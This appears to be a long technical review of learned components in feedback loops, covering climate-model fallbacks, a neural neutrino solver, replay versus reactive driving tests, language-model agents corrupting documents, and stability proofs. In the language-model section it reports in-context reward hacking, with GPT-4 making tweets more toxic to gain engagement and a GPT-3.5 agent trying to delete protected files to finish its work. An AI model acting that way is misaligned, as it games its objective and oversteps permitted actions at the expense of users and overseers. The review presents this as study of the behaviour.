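Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Belochitski described an earlier fallback that saved time in *Compound Parameterization for a Quality Control of Outliers and Larger Errors*. They used neural networks to approximate a climate model's radiation schemes, and additional networks to predict the errors of those approximations. Where the predicted error exceeds a threshold, the model uses the original scheme instead. Over 40 simulated years, this usually happened at 0.05 to 0.1% of grid points per step, and never at more than about 0.6%. The combined scheme for sunlight was still about 20 times faster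 than the original.

This was a favourable case, because the simulated climate was almost identical to the reference even without the fallback. The climate model filtered out the occasional large errors before they could accumulate. Krasnopolsky and colleagues added the fallback as a precaution for less robust models.

A fallback can also be in constant use. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that corrects the errors of a coarse climate model. The model ran for a year when the network corrected only temperature and humidity, but crashed after 38 days when it also corrected the winds. The researchers then added detectors that switched off the correction in atmospheric columns unlike the training data.

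| Corrections, including winds | Columns left uncorrected | Temperature error | Rainfall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.09 K | 1.78 mm/day |
| No detector | 0% | Crashed after 38 days | Crashed after 38 days |
| Range check on temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 K | 3.57 mm/day |
| Similarity check on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 K | 1.40 mm/day |
| Similarity check on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 K | 1.24 mm/day |

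The range check flags a column if the temperature at any level is outside the range in the training data, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. With this check, the model completed the year, but its climate was much worse than with no network. The similarity check, a one-class support vector machine, scores how closely a whole column resembles the training columns. With either version of this check, the model did better than the uncorrected model on every measure.

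Sanford and colleagues set the similarity threshold at the lowest score of any training column, so the check would have flagged none of the training data. In the coupled run, it flagged about half the columns. The network's own influence on the run explains much of this. The same temperature check flagged 40% of columns when the network corrected the winds, but only 2.5% when it did not.

Leaving half the columns to the fallback requires no extra computation here, because the conventional physics runs everywhere anyway and the network only adds to it. Falling back does require extra computation when the network is supposed to replace a computationally intensive solver.

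### A neutrino solver in a collapsing star

Thümmler and Kuroda tested that case in a one-dimensional simulation of a massive star's collapsing core. Neutrinos carry energy through the core and exchange it with the surrounding matter. An exact solver calculates this exchange by repeated approximation in every grid cell at every step. The simulation takes 53,203 steps to reach core bounce, when the core becomes as dense as an atomic nucleus and rebounds.

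The solver accounts for only 11.9% of the running time before bounce and 16.9% after, measured on the processor that determines the overall speed. Even a network that took no time to run could therefore make the simulation only 1/(1 − 0.169) ≈ 1.2 times as fast. The solver had looked like an ideal target because it takes more time per call than any other physics routine in the code, uses data from only one cell at a time, and can supply exact answers for training. Thümmler and Kuroda at first mistook the long time per call for a large share of the total and expected a speedup of about 2.7 times. When they timed a network that was 5.8 times faster per call than the solver, the whole simulation ran at about the same speed as before.

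Some outputs were highly accurate on stored data. One network had an R² of 0.98 for the electron fraction, the number of electrons per proton or neutron, but it ended the simulation within two steps in the coupled run.

The cause was the energy of the matter, which changes so little that its stored value stays exactly the same in 59% of steps. The network's error was about 5,500 times larger than a typical true change. The code calculates density from energy and other quantities, and a 5% error in energy is enough to make the density fall by a factor of about 100. Thümmler and Kuroda solved this by having the network predict electron fraction and entropy, from which the code calculates the energy using a known formula. The simulation then lasted 102 steps instead of 2. The liquid-and-ice rule in climate models also replaces a prediction with an exact relation.

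### Fourteen networks in two groups

Thümmler and Kuroda compared networks trained on different parts of the star to find out whether offline error could identify the best network. The specialists were trained on only the two innermost cells, and the generalists on 128 cells across the whole star. With five seeds each, the specialists lasted 70 to 102 steps and the generalists 13 to 29. Yet on a common test set, a specialist had an average error of 0.150 in electron fraction, compared with 0.023 for a generalist.

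Offline error and survival had a correlation of +0.73 across all fourteen networks, but this fell to −0.04 once Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for the kind of network. The first figure is misleading because the specialists had larger errors and also survived longer.

The correlation was +0.60 among specialists and −0.31 among generalists, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. With groups this small, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, so the result is compatible with the link between accuracy and survival that Ott and colleagues found among 108 more varied networks.

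Small differences in offline error did not help choose between similar networks. Two versions of one network had errors within 3% of each other but survived 56 and 397 steps.

Repeating the training with five seeds also overturned two of Thümmler and Kuroda's earlier conclusions. Doubling the network's width and giving more weight to the dense core had each looked clearly harmful in a single run, but neither made a detectable difference across the five.

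### How far the loop moved from its data

The remaining failure was a slow drift in electron fraction. To measure how unfamiliar the states had become, Thümmler and Kuroda calculated the distance from each state in the network-driven run to its five nearest neighbours in the real data. These distances were 73 times larger than the distances between real states. Entropy reached 62 in that run but never exceeded 7.8 in the real data.

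This measures self-induced shift directly, whereas most of the climate studies could only infer it. It also explains why adding ordinary training data did not help. A network trained on 2.3 million examples from all cells still crashed after about 100 steps, because no real collapse passes through the states that the network had created. Forcing individual variables back into their normal range did not help either, as the run crashed at about the same step but failed a different check.

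Dataset aggregation adds the missing states to the training data, and it worked fairly well before core bounce. Survival was 102 steps before aggregation and 150, 116, 286 and 163 steps after the four successive rounds. It reached 557 steps when Thümmler and Kuroda kept the best network from each round and gave recent states more weight.

After core bounce, the same procedure cut average survival from 64 steps to 6, and all five networks in the test got worse. Thümmler and Kuroda think the added states came from runs that were already failing, and that learning to correct them made the network behave worse near real states. A result from before bounce supports this. When the training set included the chaotic states from just before a crash, the new network crashed at step 2.

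They also penalized large slopes in the network's response to variables that are fed back as inputs. Combined with aggregation, this produced a run of 2,625 steps before core bounce. Runs with five new seeds lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps, with a median of 1,086, so the first result was unusually lucky.

The same weights can give very different results. Thümmler and Kuroda evaluated one network with two arithmetic routines, a simple loop and an optimized library. For a single call, the outputs differed by less than one part in a thousand trillion. The run with the simple loop passed 2,000 steps, while the run with the library crashed at step 293. The library run crashed at the same step every time it was repeated, so the difference came from rounding errors that the feedback amplified. Survival time therefore depends on the software build as well as the network.

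### The break-even point for a fallback

Thümmler and Kuroda next added a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a state x lies from the average training state m, taking into account the spread of each variable and the correlations between them:

distance² = (x − m)ᵀ·C⁻¹·(x − m)

C is the covariance matrix of the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the exact solver handles the cell. This prevented crashes throughout a test of more than 1,000 steps.

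Whether such a fallback saves time depends on four numbers: f, the solver's share of the original running time; d, the share of cells that the detector sends to the solver; and r and g, the running times of the network and the detector as fractions of the time one solver call takes.

Every cell pays g for the detector. A share d then pays 1 for the solver, and the remaining 1 − d pays r for the network. Compared with using the solver everywhere, the cost of this part of the simulation is

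c = g + d + (1 − d)·r

The rest of the simulation still takes 1 − f of the original time, so the speed relative to the original is

S = 1/(1 − f + f·c)

Before core bounce, the measured values were f = 0.119, d = 0.968, r = 0.17 and g = 0.391. This gives

c = 0.391 + 0.968 + 0.032 × 0.17 ≈ 1.364

S = 1/(0.881 + 0.119 × 1.364) ≈ 0.96

The fallback makes the simulation about 4% slower than using the solver alone. It breaks even when c = 1, which means

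d = (1 − g − r)/(1 − r)

The break-even point does not depend on the solver's share f, which affects only how much time a fallback can save or waste. With the measured timings, the fallback breaks even when 53% of cells go to the solver, but the detector sent 96.8% of them there.

A cheaper detector raises the break-even point but hardly changes the outcome. The last column applies the formula with d kept at 0.968.

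| Detector | Cost g | Break-even share d | Relative speed S |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0.391 | 53% | 0.96 |
| Faster compiler settings | 0.153 | 82% | 0.99 |
| Correlations ignored | 0.016 | 98% | 1.001 |

Even a detector that took no time to run would make the simulation only 0.3% faster. If the loop had stayed so close to the training data that only 0.1% of cells needed the solver, as in the radiation study, the deployed detector would have made the simulation about 5% faster.

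Run times have to be measured in the actual simulation. Thümmler and Kuroda first timed the detector in a separate test program and got g = 0.031, about 13 times too low. Most of the difference came from compiler settings and memory effects.

### Why the detector deferred almost everything

A more robust network barely reduced the use of the solver. Of two networks trained for the outer part of the star, one survived a median of 326 steps and the other 82, yet the detector sent 98.1% of cells to the solver with the first and 99.7% with the second. A detector based on disagreement among several networks recognized drifted states better but still sent 94% of cells to the solver.

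Thümmler and Kuroda argue that the closed loop had moved outside the training data in almost every cell. A detector that works correctly must then flag almost every cell. Using the exact solver in those cells doesn't return them to states like those in the training data, because the solver calculates the right change from whatever state it receives. If that state is already wrong, the next one will usually be wrong too, and the detector will flag the cell again. Raising the threshold would let the network handle more cells, but in states where it is least reliable.

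The problem is less severe when each case starts afresh. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks to predict the state of a physical system after a chosen time in a single step. Their detector compares one prediction over the full time with two successive predictions over half the time each. The results should agree if the network is accurate. Sending the 25% of cases rated riskiest to a conventional solver cut the average error by 43 to 52%, and the system was still about three times faster than the solver alone.

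In that design, the solver takes over the whole prediction from a correct starting state, so the network's errors never affect its result. The threshold comes from validation data, and Lakshmanan and Chopra warn that it may need adjusting if conditions change substantially. The detector can also fail under such a change. For a bouncing ball with unfamiliar gravity and elasticity, it ranked the errors worse than chance at one prediction length.

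In *ANCHOR*, Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025) put the network's output into the governing equation and measure how far it is from satisfying that equation, with no comparison to training data. The solver is triggered when a running average of this mismatch gets too large. The method needs an equation to check, which a parameterization learned from coarse-grained data often lacks because it represents what the coarse equations leave out. Roy and colleagues tested the method on systems in which disturbances tend to die out and left chaotic systems for later work.

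### What one code and one star model can support

The break-even formula applies to any simulation where each cell's computing time breaks down this way. The measured inputs are much less general, because all the coupled runs and timings come from one code, one computer set-up and one model of a star with 9.6 times the Sun's mass. The solver would take a different share of the run time in another code, and a fallback would be more worthwhile where that share is large and the simulation stays close to the component's training data.

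A collapsing star is also a demanding case because it keeps moving into new conditions, whereas a stable climate returns to similar states every year. In the climate examples, use of the fallback ranged from under 0.1% of grid points in the radiation scheme to half the columns in the wind-correction study. The star example therefore shows that near-total deferral is a risk, but its deferral rate is a poor estimate for other systems.

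Thümmler and Kuroda's checklist begins with the checks that can rule out a project with the least effort. Before training anything, developers should measure the target routine's share of the running time, then time a network of realistic size inside the actual code. They should also check whether the quantity to be predicted changes by more than the network's likely error. A short trial run can then estimate d before anyone builds the full fallback. In the later steps, developers run several seeds, compare the results with a reference run, and retest every stabilizing method in each phase of the simulation.

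### A run that never crashed

The fallback prevented crashes but did not keep the simulation accurate, as a comparison with a reference run showed. Thümmler and Kuroda started two simulations from the same state before core bounce. One used only the exact solver, while the other used the solver for 99.88% of cells and the network for the remaining 0.12%. Neither crashed in 6,000 steps, but by then the central density in the run with the network was 19.9% lower than in the solver-only run.

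The density error stayed below 0.2% for about the first 600 steps. It then grew by about 0.0037 percentage points per step with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, the density would reach zero after about 28,000 steps, but a full collapse takes 53,203, so the trend could not continue unchanged, and how it would develop is unknown.

Thümmler and Kuroda attribute the drift to errors that tend to point in the same direction. On data from after core bounce, the network's mean signed error in electron fraction was 60% of its mean absolute error. For six other stars of 12 to 40 solar masses, the figure was 60 to 85%. If the errors were purely random, positive and negative ones would mostly cancel. Over 6,000 steps, independent random errors of typical size 1 would add up to about 77, but a consistent bias of 0.25 per step would add up to 1,500.

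The detector is poorly suited to catching the small errors that build up over time. It scored only 0.66 on these, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.996 for states where the network made large errors.

The steady growth fits this explanation, but an early shift in other quantities could also cause it. In a cell that Thümmler and Kuroda monitored, electron fraction and entropy shifted slightly within the first 25 steps and then stayed at a constant distance from the reference. That shift could change how fast the core contracts, so the density would keep moving away from the reference even if the network made no further errors. Switching to the solver everywhere after step 25 would test this. If the density still drifted, the early shift would be enough to explain it.

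The detector sent nearly every cell to the solver in this run, even though the central density was almost correct for 600 steps. The 73-fold distance came from runs that the network drove, so it can't show how unfamiliar the states were here. Part of the deferral may come from a strict threshold or from gaps in the training data. Applying the detector to a solver-only simulation would show how often it rejects correct states.

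In another experiment after core bounce, a run that finished was even less realistic than one that crashed. The network supplied electron fraction and entropy at every step, while the exact solver updated the neutrinos every 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps. Only the run that used the solver at every step crashed. The other three finished, but their central densities were hundreds of millions of times too low.

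## The same gap in driving systems and language-model agents

A learned component that steers a car or edits files affects its own later inputs, because its actions change where the car is on the road, how other people respond, and what the stored documents contain. Offline scores can therefore mislead here too, although the evidence is thinner than in climate modelling.

### Replay tests and reactive tests

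Many driving networks learn by copying a skilled driver, and the cheapest way to test one is on recordings. In a replay test, the network receives recorded camera images and plans a path for the next few seconds. The software then measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The plan never moves a car, so even a bad plan doesn't change the next image.

In a reactive test, the network drives a simulated car, usually in an open-source program called CARLA. Steering left changes the camera view, and nearby cars may brake or swerve in response. Researchers count completed routes, collisions and traffic violations.

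Some tests combine features of offline and closed-loop testing. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 800 real traffic scenes from 15 intersections in the CARLA simulator. The tested car moves freely, but all other road users follow recorded paths. The test can therefore show whether a network recovers from its own mistakes, but not how other drivers would respond to them. Yu and colleagues chose recorded traffic partly because existing models of reactive traffic can behave unstably at busy intersections.

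Replay tests remain in use. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) scores driving through highway work zones by distance from the recorded path and by collisions with recorded obstacles. The distance measure is weak because it treats the human's path as the only correct one. Moving left into an empty lane can give the same error as moving right into a lane with a car in it.

### Equal errors, different driving

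In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator. They compared each network's steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed. For the half of the networks with the lowest offline error, the correlation between squared error and trip completion had a magnitude of only 0.39 in a town and weather absent from the training data.

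Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake in a turn can end a trip but hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

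Better recordings raised the correlation more than better formulas did. It rose to 0.54 when the test data included drives in which the software had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which show roughly what a car sees after it has turned off course. These recordings contain some of the states that a network's own errors would produce. The best formula reached 0.65 with the original recordings. It ignored small steering errors and checked only whether the network chose left, right or straight ahead.

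Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, 2025) repeated the comparison on more complex routes and found even weaker correlations. They then gave more weight to errors in scenes where the network's output was uncertain, measured by how much it varied across several runs with random parts of the network switched off. The new score improved the correlation by more than 13% over earlier offline scores, and the improvement was larger on a small remote-controlled car outdoors. The score combines several errors with optimized weights, so part of the gain may come from fitting.

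### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also score well by mistaking an effect for a cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can predict braking from the light alone. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that relies only on the light won't start braking. The convection networks that inferred storms from the moisture those storms had carried upward made the same mistake.

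de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which one network received the car's recent path and another did not. The network with the path predicted held-out driving better, but it covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

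Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that contains the true causes. To find it, researchers either let the network act or ask an expert what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions. Both options require information missing from the original recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses the same problem, which is still current, by using gaze data to keep networks from learning such shortcuts.

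### A safety-aware score and eight driving methods

NAVSIM, a newer test on real recordings, scores what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds while everyone else kept to their recorded paths. Its score for one scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures its safety margin before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. A car with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks on everything else receives about 0.92 overall. If it causes a crash that sets NC to zero, its overall score is zero.

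*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with results from Bench2Drive, a reactive test with 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. For example, a car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

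Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 methods, without running new driving tests, and found complete pairs of scores for eight. They left out methods whose authors had used different versions for the two tests. For distance from the recorded path, they used a separate set of seven methods.

| Offline score | Methods | Rank correlation with reactive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
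| Collision avoidance (NC) | 8 | 0.45 |
| Progress (EP) | 8 | 0.83 |
| Full NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |

Distance measures error, so a good distance measure would have a correlation near −1. The published value is −0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero; with seven methods, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.79. Recalculating it from the seven published pairs gives −0.14, and leaving out the worst-driving method changes that to +0.37. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

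The correlation of 0.90 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The two main results also don't compare the scores directly, because they share only three methods and the seven-method comparison penalized slow driving more heavily.

NAVSIM ranks three of the 28 pairs of methods in the wrong order, and all three pairs are among the five best methods. For those five, the rank correlation falls to 0.60. Offline error had the same weakness in the climate studies. Ranking is also harder because chance can shift the same method's reactive score by about 5 points between runs.

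The clearest misranking is that of SafeDrive, a method that came third on NAVSIM but fifth in reactive driving. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safety margin. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which can make a car too slow to finish its route, but the published scores don't establish this. Both methods that overtook SafeDrive had lower progress scores on NAVSIM, and the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight methods reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Caution may still play a part, for example if SafeDrive gets stuck in reactive traffic.

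### Why the two tests still disagree

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why replay and reactive tests disagree. First, self-induced shift occurs only in the reactive test. Second, replay tests often penalize safe alternatives to the recorded path. Third, they usually leave out other drivers' reactions and traffic violations. Fourth, results in a reactive test also depend on the simulator, chance events, and the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking.

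NAVSIM reduces the second problem and part of the third, because it checks for collisions and road boundaries instead of similarity to one path. It cannot show how other drivers would react or what would happen after the four seconds. Guan and colleagues note that rankings still change between the tests and that some of NAVSIM's component scores are now too close to their maximum to separate the best methods. They recommend at least one test on real recordings and one reactive test.

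There is fairly strong evidence that a better offline score can narrow the gap, since Codevilla et al., Aich et al. and Wang et al. all found improvements with different networks and scores. How much it narrows the gap is less certain, because the highest correlation comes from eight methods that also differ in their sensors, training data and network design. Wang et al. cite work at Waymo in which offline error and reactive failures fell together predictably as one family of networks received more data and computation, but this relationship did not hold across families. An offline score can therefore help developers discard weak candidates, but the evidence doesn't support using it alone to choose the safest of several good ones.

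### When a language model reads its own results

A language-model agent chooses actions, such as running code or posting a message, and receives the results as new input. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in much the same form as a climate model's.

Their study builds on experiments by Pan and colleagues from 2024. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets became more toxic. In another task, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files so that it could complete more of its work. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking: over repeated cycles, an agent gets better at its stated goal while its behaviour becomes less safe, even though the model's parameters don't change. A test of only the first tweet would miss the rise in toxicity.

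Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 3.1. About half of runs would show a rise by chance if there were no trend, so the effect is small for GPT-3.5. In separate simulated tasks with software tools, the models behaved unsafely in 22 to 33% of cases.

Their remedy prompts the model to list safety constraints before it acts, then generates and combines several candidate actions and selects one that balances safety and effectiveness. With GPT-4, the share of tweet runs with rising toxicity fell from 76% to 37%, and unsafe behaviour in the tool tasks fell from 22% to 7%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 judged the engagement, so the results may not carry over to newer models or real audiences.

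*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that optimizing language models to compete for audiences brought small competitive gains along with sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

### Twenty edits to the same document

More recent models also damage their later inputs through ordinary mistakes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model edited a document, then received its edited version with the next request. Every request began a new session, so earlier mistakes could affect later work only through the document.

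Laban and colleagues used pairs of edits that cancel out, so they knew the correct result without writing it by hand. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger.

After 20 edits, the three models named above had lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content. Short tests sometimes missed large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Across all 19 models, however, the published scores after two edits and after 20 have a rank correlation of 0.97, so the short test ranks a varied group well even though it can't reliably separate models with similar scores.

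The damage accumulated without speeding up. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after the first pair of edits. If it had lost the same fraction in each of ten pairs, it would have ended at about 56, but it ended at 71.5. This is closer to drift than to the exponential growth behind some climate-model crashes. Most of the loss came from occasional large mistakes. For GPT 5.4, pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for 81% of the total loss.

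Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but most did much worse on other types of document. Newer models may lose less, since the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether seeing mistakes in its earlier turns makes a model more likely to err. They asked models to keep a running total and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were also affected. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Reasoning may let a model disregard an old mistake, but it can't restore text that an earlier edit deleted if no copy remains.

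Coding agents can also make their own later work harder. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended code they had written, and the code's quality steadily declined. Better instructions improved the early code but did not stop the decline. Feedback can also help models correct themselves, though some models use it better than others. *Seq@K* (2026) gave 16 leading models feedback after each failed attempt at a problem, and they often ranked differently than they did when their attempts were independent.

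### How the three settings differ

| | Climate component | Driving network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference truth | A detailed cloud simulation can often supply it | Usually one human path, though others may be safe | Often missing outside specially designed tasks |
| Reactions | Winds respond according to known equations | Other road users make their own decisions | Readers, users and software respond |
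| Visible failure | A crash is obvious; drift requires a reference run | A collision is obvious; excessive caution is less so | Damage to a document can go unnoticed |
| Simulator | The host model is the system in which the component will run | CARLA stands in for real roads and drivers | Another language model may stand in for tools or an audience |

How well a successful test predicts performance in real use depends on the quality of the simulator. A coupled climate run tests a component in the system it was built for, even if that system represents the real atmosphere imperfectly. A driving network that passes in CARLA must still operate around real people, whose reactions the simulator may model incorrectly. The tweet experiments are further from real use because they replace the audience with a language model's estimate of engagement.

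Human reactions also make self-induced shift harder to measure. If a slow self-driving car prompts drivers behind it to overtake, its network will encounter more overtaking cars than the recordings contain. Researchers can't reproduce this by replaying recorded traffic, and a simulator reproduces it only if the simulated drivers respond realistically.

When a failure is visible, developers at least know that something went wrong. A damaged ledger may look normal until someone compares it with the original, and by then the agent may have used it for many later edits.

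## What can be proved about a loop with a neural network in it

Even a ten-year coupled run follows only one path through the possible states, whereas a proof can cover every state in a region, including states unlike any in the training data. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, notes that training a controller on sampled states usually doesn't guarantee a stable loop away from those samples. Control engineers have three main ways to get such a guarantee: the small-gain condition, contraction and Lyapunov functions. All three depend on how the whole loop responds to a change, not on the network's average error.

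### The small-gain condition

A component's gain is the most it can magnify the difference between two inputs. A component f has a gain of at most γ if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ γ·|x − y| for all x and y

When two components feed each other, a disturbance that travels once around the loop returns multiplied by at most the product of their gains. The loop is therefore stable if

γ₁·γ₂ < 1

In the two-mode example, the resolved dynamics and the network can't serve as the two components, because the resolved dynamics grow by 10% per step on their own and have no finite gain. The condition does work if one component is the true loop, with its factor of 0.95, and the other is the network's error e:

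x(t+1) = 0.95·x(t) + e(x(t))

The true loop has a gain of 20, since it turns a constant push of b into a shift of 20b. If the slope of e never exceeds L in size, the condition is 20·L < 1, or L < 0.05. This requires the learned slope to be within 0.05 of the true one in every state.

The network with an R² of 0.9999 had a slope error of 0.15 on mode 2, which makes the product 3. A low mean squared error doesn't show that a network meets this requirement. The ripple mentioned earlier, 0.001·sin(1000x), is tiny, but its slope reaches 20 times the allowance.

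The condition can also reject a stable loop. A network with a slope of −0.30 instead of −0.15 damps too strongly, but the loop is stable, with a factor of 0.80. The product of the gains is still 3 because gain does not depend on the sign of the response.

Weather poses a more basic difficulty because the real atmosphere magnifies small differences even without a network in the loop. The true loop therefore has no finite gain of this kind, and the condition allows no error in the slope.

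### Contraction

A loop that turns state x into g(x) at each step is contracting if all nearby runs converge:

d(g(x), g(y)) ≤ ρ·d(x, y), with ρ < 1

Here d measures distance. In the true two-mode loop, ρ is 0.95, so any difference between two runs shrinks to 1% of its original size in 90 steps.

Whether differences between states shrink at every step depends on how distance is measured. Suppose one step turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂). The state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), which is about twice as far from zero, although both variables eventually decay to zero. If the distance gives x₂ ten times as much weight as x₁, the distance between any two states shrinks by at least 38% per step. Researchers therefore often train a second network to supply a suitable distance, which can vary from state to state.

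Contraction suits a drone that should return to its planned path after a gust, but not a simulated atmosphere, where two realistic runs should diverge.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, much like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the last condition as

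V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κ·V(x), with κ > 0

Suppose this holds at every state where V is below some level c, and no step from those states leaves the region the proof covers. Then any run that starts with V below c keeps V below c and approaches the target. Those starting states form a certified region of attraction.

For the two-mode example, V = x₁² + x₂² works. The true loop reduces it by 9.75% per step. With the network that ignores mode 2, a disturbance in that mode raises V by 21% per step, so the proof correctly fails.

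A weaker version, in which V has to fall only when it is large, also fits chaotic systems. It keeps the state within limits but lets it vary unpredictably inside them. The three-variable Lorenz system has such a function. For a climate model, such a proof could rule out runaway growth but not drift, because a badly biased climate can also stay within the limits.

### Bounding a network's gain

A typical network layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1. It can stretch a difference by at most the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, which is the largest stretch W gives to any input. Multiplying the norms gives a limit for the whole network:

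γ ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_L‖

According to *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024), the earliest way to bound a network's gain was to multiply the norms of its layers' weight matrices. This bound is often very loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the same disturbance as much as it can. For example, a block with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, so its gain is 1. Its two matrices each have a norm of √2, so the bound is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still return x, but the bound is 1,024.

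*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a tighter method, LipSDP. It solves an optimization problem to find the smallest bound on the network's gain that it can prove from the known limits on the activation functions' slopes. The exact gain is NP-hard to compute, as *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out, so no known method finds it quickly for every network.

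Developers can instead build a limit on gain into the network, for example by dividing each matrix by its norm during training. The limit then holds for every input, unlike the slope penalty that lengthened survival in the stellar-collapse code. But a low gain doesn't make a loop stable. In the two-mode example, a network needs a slope below −0.10 to stop the growth, so one with a gain under 0.10 can't stop it. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami allowed a gain of 84 for a controller that balances a pole on a cart in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026).

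Even knowing the exact gain may not be enough to prove stability, because the gain doesn't include the slope's sign. A gain of 0.15 fits the correct slope of −0.15, but it also fits +0.15, which would make each mode grow by 25% per step. A proof for this loop needs upper and lower limits on the slope itself.

Some constants are hard to bound even in a system with one state variable. Lippi proves that a network can safely keep learning during operation if its learning rate stays below a limit set by the curvature of the training loss. For the simulated joint, Lippi calls bounding that curvature intractable and instead uses a rule of thumb to cap the size of each update.

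### Checking every state in a region

To use a Lyapunov function, a verifier must prove that an expression F(x), such as V(x) − V(g(x)), is positive throughout a region. The program α,β-CROWN, which the tutorial by Li and colleagues explains, begins with a box of states and encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 1, for example, max(0, x) lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. Combining the lines gives a lower bound on F for the whole box.

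If the limit is positive, the program has verified the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again, because the lines fit more closely over a smaller range. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

The number of boxes can rise quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables and 10 billion for ten. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking a Lyapunov function made of linear pieces is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

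Choosing the pieces well can still shorten the check. Yarbrough and colleagues split the region along the boundaries between the linear pieces of the network that represents V. Within each piece the slope of V is constant, so only the system's equations remain nonlinear. For a robot arm with four state variables, their program checked a valid function in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN had not finished after an hour.

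### What verified controllers have achieved

The largest regions come from two studies. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) expands the training region as the controller improves. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a controller and a distance metric together and builds the proof into the training objective.

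| Study | System | State variables | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 72% of a box covering all angles and speeds up to 3 rad/s | 0.7 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | 5.4% of a box with the pole within 0.4 rad of upright | 13 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Pole on a cart | 4 | Average volume of about 306 | 21 hours |
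| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | All angles and speeds within π/8 of zero | 53 minutes, with training |
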